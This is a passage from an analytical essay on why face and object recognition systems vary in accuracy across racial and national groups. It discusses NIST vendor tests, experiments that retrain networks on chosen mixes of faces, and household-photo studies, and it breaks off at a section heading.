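In the large experiment, the two faces in a pair could differ in sex or age as well as identity. For a more controlled comparison, the researchers selected 40 East Asian and 40 Caucasian pairs of medium difficulty, matched for sex and showing only young adults. Half the pairs of each race showed the same person twice. The researchers tested both fused algorithms and 26 students at a Texas university on these pairs. Sixteen of the students were Caucasian and 10 were East Asian. They saw each pair for two seconds and rated how sure they were that both faces were of the same person.

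The researchers scored the students with a measure called A′, which combines the share of same-person pairs a student accepted (*H*) with the share of different-person pairs the student wrongly accepted (*F*):

A′ = ½ + (*H* − *F*)(1 + *H* − *F*) / [4*H*(1 − *F*)]

A student who accepted 80 per cent of the genuine pairs and 20 per cent of the others would score ½ + (0.6 × 1.6)/(4 × 0.8 × 0.8), or about 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect performance gives 1. For the algorithms, the researchers used the area under the curve, which has the same scale and summarises accuracy across all thresholds.

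The students showed the usual other-race effect. Caucasian students were much more accurate on Caucasian faces, and East Asian students were slightly more accurate on East Asian ones. Both algorithms did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western algorithm. The algorithms' accuracy also changed more with the race of the faces than the students' did.

East Asian faces were easier in the large experiment and harder in this one. Phillips and colleagues think the main reason is the measure used here, the area under the curve. It gives equal weight to every false match rate from 0 to 1, including rates at which a system would let in half of all strangers. Rates below 0.001, where security systems operate, make up only a thousandth of that range. An algorithm can therefore do better on one race at those low rates and still have a larger area for the other. With only 20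 different-person pairs per race, this experiment couldn't have measured such low rates, because a single false match would be a rate of 5 per cent.

### What the algorithms had learned from

NIST received the algorithms as finished programs, without source code or training data, so Phillips and colleagues could only suggest a cause. All the developers had taken part in an earlier NIST challenge, which used photographs from the same site as some of those in the 2006 competition. About 70 per cent of the faces in the challenge photographs were Caucasian and 22 per cent East Asian. Every team probably used these photographs to prepare, which could explain why even the East Asian algorithm did better on Caucasian faces in the smaller experiment. East Asian teams may also have trained on private collections with more East Asian faces.

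The East Asian students were in a similar position, since they lived in a mostly Caucasian city but had presumably known many East Asian people. The comparison fits the contact hypothesis, but the researchers thought it equally possible that the Caucasian faces in this set were easier to tell apart.

If the researchers are right about the training data, the developers' country matters mainly because it affects which photographs are easy to get. But the crossover alone doesn't rule out other explanations, such as developers tuning an algorithm on local test images.

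### One threshold for 24 countries

By 2019, neural networks had replaced most of the older methods, and NIST could test on a much larger scale. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) examined 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers. It used 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government collections: police mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings.

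To compare people from different parts of the world, they took good-quality application portraits of people born in 24 countries. They chose countries where there had been relatively little long-distance immigration, so that country of birth could roughly stand in for race. They compared each of about 442,000 of these portraits with each of about 442,000 portraits of other people, which made 195 billion comparisons for each of 126 verification algorithms.

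For each algorithm, they set the threshold that gave a false match rate of 0.00003 on mugshots of white men in the United States, and applied it to everyone. They criticise the common academic practice of comparing groups at equal false match rates, as the 2011 study did, because it hides how often a system with a fixed threshold would falsely match different people in each group.

A thief who wants to use a stolen passport will pick one from someone of the same sex and of similar age and appearance, so Grother and colleagues also compared strangers of the same country, sex and age group. False match rates within each country were more than ten times those for random pairs.

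One example is an algorithm from Imperial College London. When it compared faces of different people of the same sex and country, but any age, its false match rate was 0.0024 for Vietnamese faces, about fifty times the rate of 0.000046 for Polish faces. If 10,000 people each tried to get through a gate with the passport of a random compatriot of their own sex, the system would let in about 24 of them if they were Vietnamese and, on average, less than one if they were Polish.

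A fifty-fold difference in false match rates can come from a much smaller difference in scores. If the scores of strangers followed a normal curve, a false match rate of 0.000046 would put the threshold about 3.9 standard deviations above the average Polish score, and a rate of 0.0024 would put it about 2.8 standard deviations above the average Vietnamese score. If both sets of scores were equally spread, the Vietnamese scores would be about 1.1 standard deviations higher on average. Few pairs of strangers score near the threshold, so a modest rise in scores multiplies the number that reach it.

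*FRTE Demographics*, NIST's page for its later results, attributes differences in false matches to shifts of this kind, which it says can occur when a group is under-represented in the training photographs. This closely resembles Valentine's face space, in which unfamiliar kinds of face lie too close together. An algorithm's lists of numbers are points in a space, and two strangers whose points lie close together get a high similarity score.

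In the 2019 tests, false match rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, even in good portraits. They were generally highest among people from East Africa, West Africa and East Asia, and lowest among Eastern Europeans. False non-match rates varied much less, usually by a factor below 3, and depended more on photo quality.

### The Chinese exceptions

Several algorithms from China didn't fit this pattern and had low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on Caucasian faces. Grother and colleagues name the developers as Megvii, Meiya, Hikvision, Dahua, X-Laboratory, Yitu and Shanghai University's film academy. An algorithm from Tencent behaved similarly, though less so for Southeast Asian faces. One from Star Hybrid had the advantage only in comparisons involving Chinese people.

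Grother and colleagues call the developer's location "a proxy for the race demographics of the data they used in training". They think location in China matters because developers there are likely to have trained on photographs of Chinese people. Yitu gave some direct support for this at a London meeting in 2017, when it said its training data included around a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. But Grother and colleagues did not know whether this was all of Yitu's data. They only ran the programs that developers sent them, and did not study what caused any of the differences.

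When NIST announced the results, it said there was no dramatic difference in false match rates between Asian and Caucasian faces "for algorithms developed in Asia". That is too broad, because algorithms from the Chinese developers SenseTime and Deepglint, which were among the more accurate, had the usual high false match rates across East Asia. The report also names Alphaface as an example of these high rates, but one of its footnotes lists Alphaface among the developers with low rates on East Asian faces.

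Being based in China therefore wasn't enough to remove the problem. Training data could explain this, because a Chinese company doesn't have to train on Chinese faces. By 2019, developers anywhere could download large public sets of labelled photographs. But we don't know what SenseTime and Deepglint trained on, so we can't use them to confirm this explanation.

The pattern also did not appear in South Asia. Grother and colleagues found that the few algorithms they understood to come from India and Bangladesh, made by Lookman and TigerIT, had the same high false match rates on South Asian faces as algorithms from elsewhere. They couldn't run the comparison for Africa. One of their charts marks algorithms by the developer's country, and none of its 20 countries is African. Almost every algorithm had its highest false match rate on Somali faces, but we can't tell from these tests whether a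 Somali or Kenyan team would have done better.

### Yitu's advantage country by country

The report prints full results for the Imperial College and Yitu algorithms, which makes it possible to see where Yitu's advantage lies. These are the rates at which each algorithm falsely matched two men aged 35 to 50 from the same country, converted from the logarithms in the report's charts:

| Men from | Imperial College London | Yitu | How many times rarer with Yitu |
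|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 31,000 | 1.0 |
| China | 1 in 980 | 1 in 34,000 | 35 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 680 | 1 in 9,100 | 13 |
| Korea | 1 in 930 | 1 in 10,000 | 11 |
| Japan | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 7,200 | 6.5 |
| Philippines | 1 in 780 | 1 in 3,400 | 4.4 |
| India | 1 in 3,800 | 1 in 22,000 | 5.8 |
| Nigeria | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 9,100 | 4.3 |

Yitu's algorithm had fewer false matches for men from every non-European country in the table, including Nigeria and India, so part of its advantage must be general quality. But the improvement was by far the largest for Chinese men. It was about the same for Filipino men as for Nigerian men, although NIST counts the Philippines as part of East Asia. If the algorithm had adapted to East Asian faces as a race, we would expect a more even improvement across the region. We would expect a billion photographs of Chinese nationals to produce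 a particular fit to Chinese faces.

The table contains no crossover, because Imperial College's algorithm doesn't beat Yitu's anywhere. But the test made a crossover unlikely, because NIST had set both thresholds to produce the same false match rate on white American men. Unsurprisingly, the two algorithms then had nearly the same rate on Polish men. To find a crossover, we need algorithms whose rates on European faces differ.

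### More recent Chinese and Western algorithms

NIST still tests verification algorithms and publishes a table of how their errors vary between groups, last updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, NIST divides the false match rate on East Asian faces by the rate on East European faces. It measures both rates at the threshold that gives the algorithm an overall false match rate of 0.00003. A ratio of 1 means that the algorithm is equally likely to mistake two strangers for the same person whether both are East Asian or both are East European. A ratio of 10 means that it makes this mistake ten times as often with East Asians, and a ratio of 0.1 means that it does so ten times as often with East Europeans.

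Each side of the ratio is a geometric mean over ten groups (five age bands for each of two sexes), which stops a single group from dominating. If an algorithm has rates of 0.0001 for one group and 0.01 for another, the ordinary average is about 0.005, which mostly reflects the second group. The geometric mean is √(0.0001 × 0.01), or 0.001.

Grother's 2026 slides chart two more algorithms in detail, one from the Slovak company Innovatrics and one from the Chinese company CloudWalk. These charts and the 2019 results are enough for a simpler version of the same calculation, with Chinese men in place of all East Asians and Polish men in place of all East Europeans. Each comparison is between two men from the same country and age group.

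| Developer | Based in | Date | Polish men | Chinese men | Chinese rate ÷ Polish rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial College London | United Kingdom | 2019 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 980 | 30 |
| Innovatrics | Slovakia | 2023 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 3,900 | 6 |
| Yitu | China | 2019 | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 34,000 | 0.9 |
| CloudWalk | China | 2020 | 1 in 6,200 | 1 in 51,000 | 0.1 |

Innovatrics's Slovak algorithm and CloudWalk's Chinese one each had fewer false matches than the other on men from closer to home. Innovatrics had about a quarter as many as CloudWalk on Polish men, while CloudWalk had about a thirteenth as many as Innovatrics on Chinese men. CloudWalk's algorithm also confuses Europeans with each other more often than it does Chinese people, the reverse of the usual result for Western algorithms. NIST had also noted in earlier slides that some Chinese algorithms have higher false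 match rates in Europe.

The exact crossover depends on the thresholds. If CloudWalk raised its threshold, it would make fewer false matches for both groups and might then beat Innovatrics on Polish men too, but it would also make more false non-matches. The ratios in the last column are more reliable evidence, because Grother and colleagues found that differences between countries look much the same at any threshold. The ratios for Innovatrics and CloudWalk differ by a factor of about 50.

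Four algorithms are too few to represent two regions, especially as the charts were published to illustrate particular points. Grother uses CloudWalk's chart to show that even a highly accurate algorithm can treat groups unequally, and adds only that "some" Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. The algorithms are also three to seven years old, but Grother (2024) still listed false matches across demographic groups among the field's unsolved problems and said that many developers had not dealt with them.

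False match rates can differ more between other groups than between people from Poland and China. The Innovatrics algorithm produced a false match in about 1 in 72 comparisons between Nigerian women over 65. An audit that checked only whether algorithms favour their developers' own region would miss this.

### Tests of single systems and commercial services

Some other studies seem relevant to developer origin but provide less evidence about it. Cavazos and colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas tested four algorithms on photographs of university volunteers. According to Grother and colleagues' summary of the results, false matches at the same threshold were about ten times as common for Asian faces as for Caucasian ones. All four algorithms would need a higher threshold for East Asian faces to equalise the two rates.

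Two of the four algorithms that Cavazos and colleagues tested came from the University of Maryland. Their study didn't compare regions, and it can't separate the influence of the developers from that of the photographs. It is mainly useful here as a warning about measurement. Cavazos and colleagues advised against using the area under the curve, the measure Phillips and colleagues had used for their 80 pairs, because two groups can have similar areas but need very different thresholds.

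The 2022 paper on face morphing also tested a neural network, which did better on East Asian pairs than on Caucasian ones. Algorithms therefore don't always do worse on East Asian faces, but the East Asian pairs may just have been easier, which a test of only one network can't rule out.

In 2019, Wang and colleagues published a comparison closer in design to the 2011 experiment. They used their own set of test photographs, Racial Faces in the Wild, to compare commercial face recognition services from the American companies Microsoft and Amazon with services from the Chinese companies Baidu and Megvii. The Chinese services did relatively better on Asian faces, and the American services on Caucasian faces. This supports the 2011 result with newer technology and different photographs. However, the comparison included only two companies from each country, and customers of a commercial service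 can't see what its developer trained it on.

### Searching a whole database

Police forces and border agencies also use face recognition for identification, which means searching a database for one person's face. A small false match rate can cause many more mistakes here, because each search compares that face with many others. If a system makes *N* independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − false match rate)<sup>*N*</sup>, or roughly *N* times the false match rate when that chance is small.

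Grother gives the example of a casino that checks its visitors against photographs of 500 known cheats. With a false match rate of 1 in a million, about 1 innocent visitor in 2,000 will trigger an alarm, so 10,000 visitors a day will produce about 5 false alarms. If the visitors and the cheats all belonged to a group with a false match rate fifty times as high, similar to the difference between Polish and Vietnamese faces in the 2019 example, the same software would produce nearly 250 false alarms a day.

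Real identification algorithms can show gaps of this size. For one algorithm Grother presents, about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women who weren't in the database returned someone else, compared with about 1 in 1,300 for East European men.

Yet some developers have largely removed these gaps. In the 2019 tests, Grother and colleagues detected no difference in false positives between groups for some identification algorithms, including ones from the French company Idemia and the Japanese company NEC. The NEC algorithm was by many measures the most accurate they had tested. They found similarly stable false positive rates in algorithms from Aware and RealNetworks in the United States, Toshiba in Japan and Tevian in Russia.

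An identification program can examine the whole database, which gives developers an extra way to correct for differences between groups. For instance, if a face resembles hundreds of people in the database unusually closely, the program could require a higher score before declaring a match. A verification program has only two photographs to compare. Developers in several countries have therefore built identification systems with no measurable regional gap, regardless of which faces were most common in their training data.

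## Networks trained on chosen mixes of faces

NIST compared finished programs, which differ in their designers and methods as well as their training photographs. Researchers who train their own networks can change the photographs and keep everything else the same. If one design does better on White faces when trained on White faces, and on Asian faces when trained on Asian faces, the difference must come from the training data, because the same people built both versions.

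### What kind of learning produces the effect

Furl, Phillips and O'Toole (2002), in *Face recognition algorithms as models of the other-race effect*, compared four classes of algorithm as possible models of the contact hypothesis. Algorithms that learned features to describe the training photographs as efficiently as possible recognised minority-race faces more accurately than majority-race faces, which is the opposite of the other-race effect. The effect appeared only in algorithms that stretched their face space along the dimensions on which the people they had learned differ.

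Discriminant analysis, an old statistical method, shows how such warping works. It gives more weight to features that vary a lot between people relative to how much they vary between photographs of one person. Suppose that in group A, nose shape varies nine times as much between people as between photographs of the same person, while eye spacing varies equally in both cases. The algorithm will then rely mostly on noses. If people from group B differ mainly in eye spacing, it will confuse them with each other. An algorithm that only describes pictures does not shrink differences in eye spacing, so it preserves the physical differences between people from B. Their faces are also unusual compared with the majority's, which may be why such algorithms recognised them better.

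Contact with one group would therefore produce the effect only if it teaches the learner to tell that group's members apart. This fits the human training studies, in which participants improved by practising on individual faces.

### Swapping the training faces

Most face recognition programs now use convolutional neural networks, which process a picture in layers. Early layers respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns. During training, the last layer has one output for each person in the training set, and the network learns to give the highest score to the person pictured. To compare faces of people outside the training set, developers usually discard this layer and compare the lists of numbers produced by the layer before it.

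Nagpal, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Learning for Face Recognition*, trained a small network called LightCNN-9 from scratch on faces of one race at a time. They call the races Race-A and Race-B, which correspond roughly to White and Black. They then measured the share of same-person pairs that each version accepted at a false match rate of 1 per cent:

| Network trained on | Accepted, Race-A faces (%) | Accepted, Race-B faces (%) |
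|---|---|---|
| Race-A | 79.2 | 34.3 |
| Race-B | 28.9 | 84.3 |

This is a complete crossover, with a gap of about 50 points on each side. But the two sets of photographs differed in more than race. The Race-A pictures came from a collection of 336 people with about 130 pictures each, and the Race-B pictures came from one of 10,409 people with about 5 each. When a network moved to the other race, the camera and setting were also unfamiliar.

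To check for this, Nagpal and colleagues tested both networks on Racial Faces in the Wild, whose photographs come from the internet. On its White faces, the Race-B network did about 22 per cent worse than the Race-A network, compared with 64 per cent worse in the main test (28.9 against 79.2). The difference between the collections probably explains much of the original gap, but some of it remains.

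Tian, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Multidimensional Face Representation in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, avoided this problem by taking all their training faces from one collection. They trained three networks with the design of VGG-Face, a well-known 16-layer network, on slightly over 100,000 photographs each. One learned from photographs of 304 White people, another from photographs of 304 Asian people, and the third from photographs of 152 of each. The researchers tested how accurately each network identified 100 new White people and 100 new Asian people.

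The version trained on White faces identified White people more accurately, by 0.56 standard deviations, and the version trained on Asian faces identified Asian people more accurately, by 0.38. The mixed version showed no significant difference, although a test with only 200 faces could have missed a small one. The reversal also appeared when Tian and colleagues repeated the training with each of two other learning rules meant to help with unbalanced data.

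The effect also appears in another type of network. Farzmahdi, Rajaei and colleagues (2016), in *A specialized face-processing network*, built a model that imitates the face-processing areas of a monkey's brain. They trained it on views of faces turning gradually from one side to the other, and it learned to link successive views of the same person. The model was better at telling apart people of the race it had been trained on, whether Asian or White.

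### Seeing faces without telling them apart

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, tested whether a network has to recognise people to develop the other-race effect, or only has to see them. They compared convolutional networks trained to recognise individual faces with others trained to recognise objects. Only the face recognition networks showed the effect. Some of the object networks had also learned to detect faces, which means noticing that a picture contains a face without identifying the person. These networks showed no effect even though the researchers had matched the amount of face experience. As in the 2002 study, the learner had to practise telling people apart to develop the effect.

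In *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*, Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) trained 1,224 networks on White adult faces only, varying the number of photographs from a handful to more than 100,000. They then tested each network on pairs of White faces and pairs of Asian faces, and scored it by the area under the curve.

| Training photographs | Lead on White faces over Asian faces |
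|---|---|
| 1–9 | 0.016 (could be chance) |
| 10–99 | 0.073 |
| 100–999 | 0.088 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 0.164 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 0.175 |

The networks also got better at Asian faces, but much more slowly, so their other-race effect came from uneven improvement. Infants seem to develop differently, since at 9 months they fail to distinguish some faces they could tell apart at 3 months.

The growing gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could also have appeared if the White pairs in the test were easier. A network that is guessing scores 0.5 on everything, so the gap would start near zero and grow as the networks improved. Guy and colleagues did not rule this out by training networks on Asian faces, and their test had only 80 pairs per race. Their result is more convincing alongside the reversal that Tian and colleagues found.

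A network has no attitude towards racial groups and can't decide to try harder with some faces than others, so these experiments show that experience alone can produce an other-race effect. Guy and colleagues acknowledge that motivation may still add to it in people. Sanchez, Martin and Soto (2026) controlled people's experience in a similar way in *Controlled Learning Histories with Artificial Races Induce an Other-Race–Like Recognition Effect*. They used artificial "races" of faces that participants could not have seen before, and produced an effect like the other-race effect.

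### Crowding in the network's internal space

The usual training method explains why practice on one group helps so little with another. The network gives every person in the training set a score *s* for each photograph, and converts the scores into probabilities:

*p*<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>*s*<sub>i</sub></sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>*s*<sub>j</sub></sup>

Suppose the training set contains only three people. For a photograph of Ana, the network gives Ana a score of 2, her lookalike Bea 1.5, and Carl, who looks nothing like her, −1. These scores convert to probabilities of about 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03. Training then raises Ana's score and lowers the other two in proportion to their probabilities, so it lowers Bea's about twelve times as much as Carl's. Over millions of such steps, the network learns whatever features separate the people it is most likely to confuse.

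A network trained only on White faces never has to learn to tell two Asian people apart. It can do so only to the extent that the features that distinguish White people also distinguish Asian people. If the training set includes just a few Asian people, the network can mostly identify them by learning that they are Asian, because that rules out nearly everyone else in the set. In both cases, the network represents different Asian people with similar lists of numbers, which would explain the extra false matches that NIST found with many algorithms.

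Tian and colleagues looked for this crowding in the original VGG-Face, whose training set was about 87 per cent White, 10 per cent Black and 2 per cent Asian. They took the network's second-to-last-layer activations for each test face and measured their distance from the average of all the faces. White faces lay farthest from the average and were the least similar to one another. Across individual faces, distance from the average had a correlation of 0.58 with accuracy, accounting for about a third of the variation in accuracy.

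Black faces were more crowded than Asian faces, although the training set included about four times as many Black people, so crowding must depend on more than how many members of a group the network has seen. Crowding also can't be the only influence on accuracy, because the network identified Black people at least as accurately as Asian people.

There is some evidence of the same crowding in people. In *Revealing the neural representations underlying other-race face perception*, Shoura, Liang and colleagues (2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of East Asian and White participants. They found it harder to tell from the recordings which face a participant was viewing when the face was of another race, and linked this to denser packing of other-race faces in face space.

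But networks don't treat race exactly as people do. In *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) tested six commercial networks on pairs of pictures, some altered so that one face appeared to be of a different race or sex. The networks matched some pairs that people would not, and those that did best on ordinary pairs made the most such matches. People seem to treat a change of apparent race as strong evidence of a different person. The networks evidently gave it less weight, so psychological theories about how people categorise faces by race may not apply to them.

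### Equal numbers of faces

If rare faces end up crowded together, training on equal numbers from each group should help. This worked for Tian and colleagues with White and Asian faces, and Guy and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Akbari and Dobs in which training on both groups substantially reduced the effect. But Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tried many more mixes and found that equal numbers did not give equal accuracy.

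They trained on a public collection, BUPT-Balancedface, which has 7,000 people in each of four groups: African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian. They tested the networks on 6,000 pairs per group from Racial Faces in the Wild, where guessing would give 50 per cent. In one experiment, each network learned from a single group. These are the results with ArcFace, a training method that demands an extra margin of separation between people, averaged over five runs:

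| Trained on | African faces (%) | Asian faces (%) | Caucasian faces (%) | Indian faces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 85.5 | 75.0 | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| Asian | 58.6 | 71.8 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| Caucasian | 71.5 | 76.4 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Indian | 61.2 | 68.5 | 73.7 | 75.8 |

Every network did best on the group it was trained on, as the rows show, but the columns show that it was not always the best network for that group. The networks trained on Caucasian and African faces both beat the Asian-trained network on Asian faces and the Indian-trained network on Indian faces. Each of those two was also the best of the four on its own group's faces. A company in Asia that trained on these Asian photographs would have built a worse system for Asian customers than a competitor that trained on the Caucasian ones.

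One possible reason is how the photographs were cropped. Gwilliam and colleagues found that faces in the Asian and Indian training pictures often filled more of the frame than faces in the test pictures, whereas the African and Caucasian training pictures matched the test pictures more closely. The networks may therefore have learned less from the Asian and Indian pictures. If so, the result would be specific to this collection and would be weak evidence about Asian or Indian faces in general.

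The researchers also suggest that some groups' faces are more useful for learning. In their networks, Caucasian and African faces were more spread out in the internal space, and training on African faces kept the other groups more distinct. Perhaps these faces vary in ways that also help to distinguish people in other groups. However, the spread could result from better photographs as well as cause better learning, and this experiment can't separate the two.

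In a larger experiment, Gwilliam and colleagues trained networks on 89 different mixes, each with 5,000 people and 18 photographs per person. They define bias as the variance of a network's accuracy across the four groups, so a network with the same accuracy on every group would have a bias of 0. For the balanced mix, the average accuracy was 74.8 per cent. Accuracy on the four groups differed from this average by −3.1, −3.1, +5.9 and +0.4 percentage points, which gives a variance of about 13.5.

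| People in the training set | African (%) | Asian (%) | Caucasian (%) | Indian (%) | Average (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7 | 71.7 | 80.7 | 75.3 | 74.8 | 13.5 |
| All African | 78.9 | 71.1 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 76.0 | 8.8 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 70.4 | 71.0 | 0.6 |
| 50% African, 50% Caucasian | 76.4 | 72.9 | 83.7 | 77.1 | 77.5 | 15.2 |

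Training only on African faces gave a lower variance and a higher average accuracy than training on the balanced mix, but accuracy was slightly lower for Asian faces and 3.4 points lower for Caucasian ones.

However, I would not read too much into the difference between 13.5 and 8.8. The experiment included 22 nearly equal mixes, in which each group made up between 23 and 30 per cent of the faces. The variances of these networks ranged from 8.2 to 14.3, with an average of 11.4, and one was lower than the all-African network's. Small changes in the mix therefore moved the variance by several points, and the exactly balanced network's variance seems to have been high by chance.

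In all of these nearly equal mixes, the network was still at least 7 points more accurate on Caucasian faces than on Asian ones. This may be partly because the Asian test pairs were harder. Balancing the training set can't correct for that, and the variance in accuracy across groups can't distinguish a harder test from a worse network.

A network can also have lower variance without being more accurate for any group, as the last two rows of the table show. The mix of African and Asian faces had the lowest variance of all 89, but mainly because it was worse at recognising Caucasian and Indian people. It did not improve accuracy for any group. The half-African, half-Caucasian network was more accurate than the balanced one for all four groups, including Asian people, whose faces were not in its training data. It still counts as more biased because it was much more accurate for Caucasian faces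 than for the others.

Gwilliam and colleagues also compared two ways of adding the same number of photographs to a balanced set. They added either 5 pictures of each person already in one group, or new people to that group with 10 pictures each. With one exception, adding pictures of the same people improved accuracy more than adding new people. When the extra pictures were of Caucasian people, accuracy rose almost equally for African and Caucasian faces. Guy and colleagues found no advantage in having more pictures per person when they divided 10,000 photographs in different ways between 50 and 1,000 people, so the advantage may depend on how many pictures per person the network already has.

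### When the network meets new faces

People seem to benefit more from contact in childhood than from later contact. Networks can also become less flexible as they train, as Achille, Rovere and Soatto showed in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* (2019) using pictures of objects. They blurred the pictures for the first part of training and then switched to sharp ones. If the blur lasted too long, the network never became as accurate as one trained on sharp pictures from the start, even with plenty of further training. When they turned the early pictures upside down instead, the network recovered fully.

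They attribute the difference to what the early layers learn. Blur removes fine edges, so the network never develops the basic features that everything else depends on. Upside-down pictures still contain those edges. Faces of an unfamiliar race have the same kinds of edge and texture as familiar ones, so I expect a network would recover from first seeing them late in training, though this experiment didn't test faces.

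*Training with degraded data for debiased representation in neural networks* describes networks that were first trained on degraded images, to imitate an infant's poor eyesight. They became less reliant on superficial features that happened to accompany the right answer in the training data. This bias is different from the other-race effect, but the result also suggests that the order of training can matter.

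Two of the face experiments also bear on late training. In one, Tian and colleagues tested the original VGG-Face by replacing its last layer and training the new one on equal numbers of White, Black and Asian people, with 100 photographs of each person. The network still identified White people more accurately than Asian people. Equal training at the end didn't make up for the earlier imbalance, but the researchers had kept the other layers fixed, so the network could not learn new features from the Asian faces.

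Nagpal and colleagues took large networks that had already learned from millions of faces and trained them further on faces of one race, a common practice called fine-tuning. They let the whole network change. Before fine-tuning, the networks used nearly the entire face. Fine-tuning on Race-A shifted their focus to the eyes, and fine-tuning on Race-B shifted it to the nose and the centre of the face, much like the networks trained on only one race. Late training can evidently still change which parts of a face a network uses. The researchers warn that it might also make the network worse at recognising everyone else, so a developer who fine-tunes on a neglected group should keep some of the original faces in the training data.

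A direct test would introduce the same new faces at different points in training. Guy and colleagues propose this, and suggest fixing the network's internal numbers once it has become good at recognizing the group of faces it first trained on, to imitate an adult brain. But fixing them would guarantee that faces introduced later have little effect. To find out whether a network has a critical period of its own, researchers would have to let those numbers change throughout training.

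## Everyday objects photographed in different countries

Programs that name the objects in a picture can fail in much the same way as face-matching programs. If nearly all the training photographs labelled "stove" show a four-ring cooker in a fitted kitchen, the program may not recognise a one-ring gas burner on a bench. With objects, wealth matters as well as place, since two families in the same city can own very different stoves.

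### Where the training pictures came from

Many developers in the 2010s used two free collections, ImageNet and Open Images, because gathering their own pictures was expensive. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (*No Classification without Representation*, 2017) used clues such as web addresses and surrounding text to estimate which countries the pictures came from. They could do this for about 2 million of the 9 million images in Open Images, and a smaller share of the 14 million in ImageNet.

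| Collection | United States (%) | India (%) | China (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 45 | 2.1 | 1 |
| Open Images | 32 | 2 | 1 |

China and India had more than a third of the world's people but supplied about 3 per cent of the pictures whose location was known. Those pictures may not be typical of the rest, but they would have to be very untypical to explain an imbalance this large.

Shankar and colleagues then asked people in Hyderabad to find online pictures of bridegrooms from their own communities. A network trained on ImageNet often labelled these pictures as chain mail. When the researchers checked which part of each picture the network had relied on most, they found it was the man's face rather than his wedding clothes. The test may have understated the problem, because the volunteers used web search, which relies partly on image recognition, and so were more likely to find pictures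 that software could already identify.

### Commercial services and a Chinese exception

Dollar Street is a collection of household photographs from around the world that includes each family's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) used about 20,000 of the pictures, from 54 countries, to test recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, IBM and Clarifai. Each service gave its five best guesses for each picture, and people in the United States judged whether any guess matched the label.

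Object-recognition accuracy was about 10 per cent lower for pictures from households with incomes below $50 a month than for pictures from households with incomes above $3,500 a month. It was also 15 to 20 percentage points lower for pictures from Somalia and Burkina Faso than for pictures from the United States.

The five commercial services the researchers tested all come from American companies. They also tested a sixth system, a network trained on an image collection from the Chinese company Tencent, and it showed the same pattern. It was probably Tencent's own network, because *Tencent ML-Images* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) describes one that Tencent released with the same design and the same ImageNet score, 78.8 per cent.

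Tencent's researchers in Shenzhen took their training pictures from two existing collections, 10.7 million from ImageNet and 6.9 million from Open Images. If those pictures came from the same countries, in the same proportions, as the ones Shankar and colleagues could locate, about 40 per cent were American and 1 per cent Chinese. So the developer was Chinese but most of the photographs were Western, and a network built on them had the same weakness as the American services.

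This result fits the idea that data matter more than the developer's country, but doesn't prove it. All six systems did worse on photographs from poorer homes, but this could also be because those photographs are harder for any system. DeVries and colleagues also didn't report each system's accuracy on photographs from Chinese homes, so the Tencent network could have had a small advantage there.

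### Why a program mistakes soap for food

An object can look different from the examples a program was trained on. For a picture of soap in a Nepalese home with an income of $288 a month, Microsoft's service returned the labels "food", "cheese", "bread", "cake" and "sandwich". Tencent's network also returned "food". For soap in a British home with an income of $1,890 a month, the services returned labels such as "sink" and "bottle", and IBM's included "soap dispenser".

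The object may also look familiar but appear in an unfamiliar setting. Toothbrushes in Western photographs are often beside a sink, so a network can learn to treat the sink as evidence of a toothbrush. In a home without a bathroom, that evidence is missing. DeVries and colleagues proposed both explanations after looking at examples, but did not measure how much each contributed.

Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, tried to measure the causes. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same kind of object, and marked what was different. They marked texture in 10.2 per cent of pictures from low-income homes but only 2.0 per cent of those from high-income homes. The researchers then calculated how over-represented each difference was among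 a model's mistakes:

error ratio = [P(difference | mistake) − P(difference)] / P(difference)

If annotators marked texture in 10 per cent of all pictures but in 30 per cent of the misread ones, the ratio would be 2. Texture, partly hidden objects and dark lighting were most strongly associated with the extra mistakes on pictures from poorer homes. A network trained to rely less on texture was 4.1 per cent more accurate on pictures from low-income homes with unusual textures, so at least part of the problem was in the model. But dark rooms and partly hidden objects would make recognition harder for anyone.

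The labels may also cause some of the apparent mistakes. Dollar Street often labels objects by their use, so a pot that keeps food cool can count as a refrigerator. *Culture Affordance Atlas* (2025) gives the example of a straw mat labelled "bed", and adds the object's ordinary name to each picture. Without that second label, a model that correctly answers "straw mat" could be marked wrong.

Gustafson and colleagues' annotators disputed 18 per cent of the labels. To check whether these labels made more sense to local people, the researchers showed the pictures to 79 people from six countries. People from the region where a picture was taken rejected its label 49 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for people from elsewhere. Regional differences in the meaning of words don't seem to explain much, but odd labels could still lower the scores for pictures of poorer homes everywhere.

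### Income or geography

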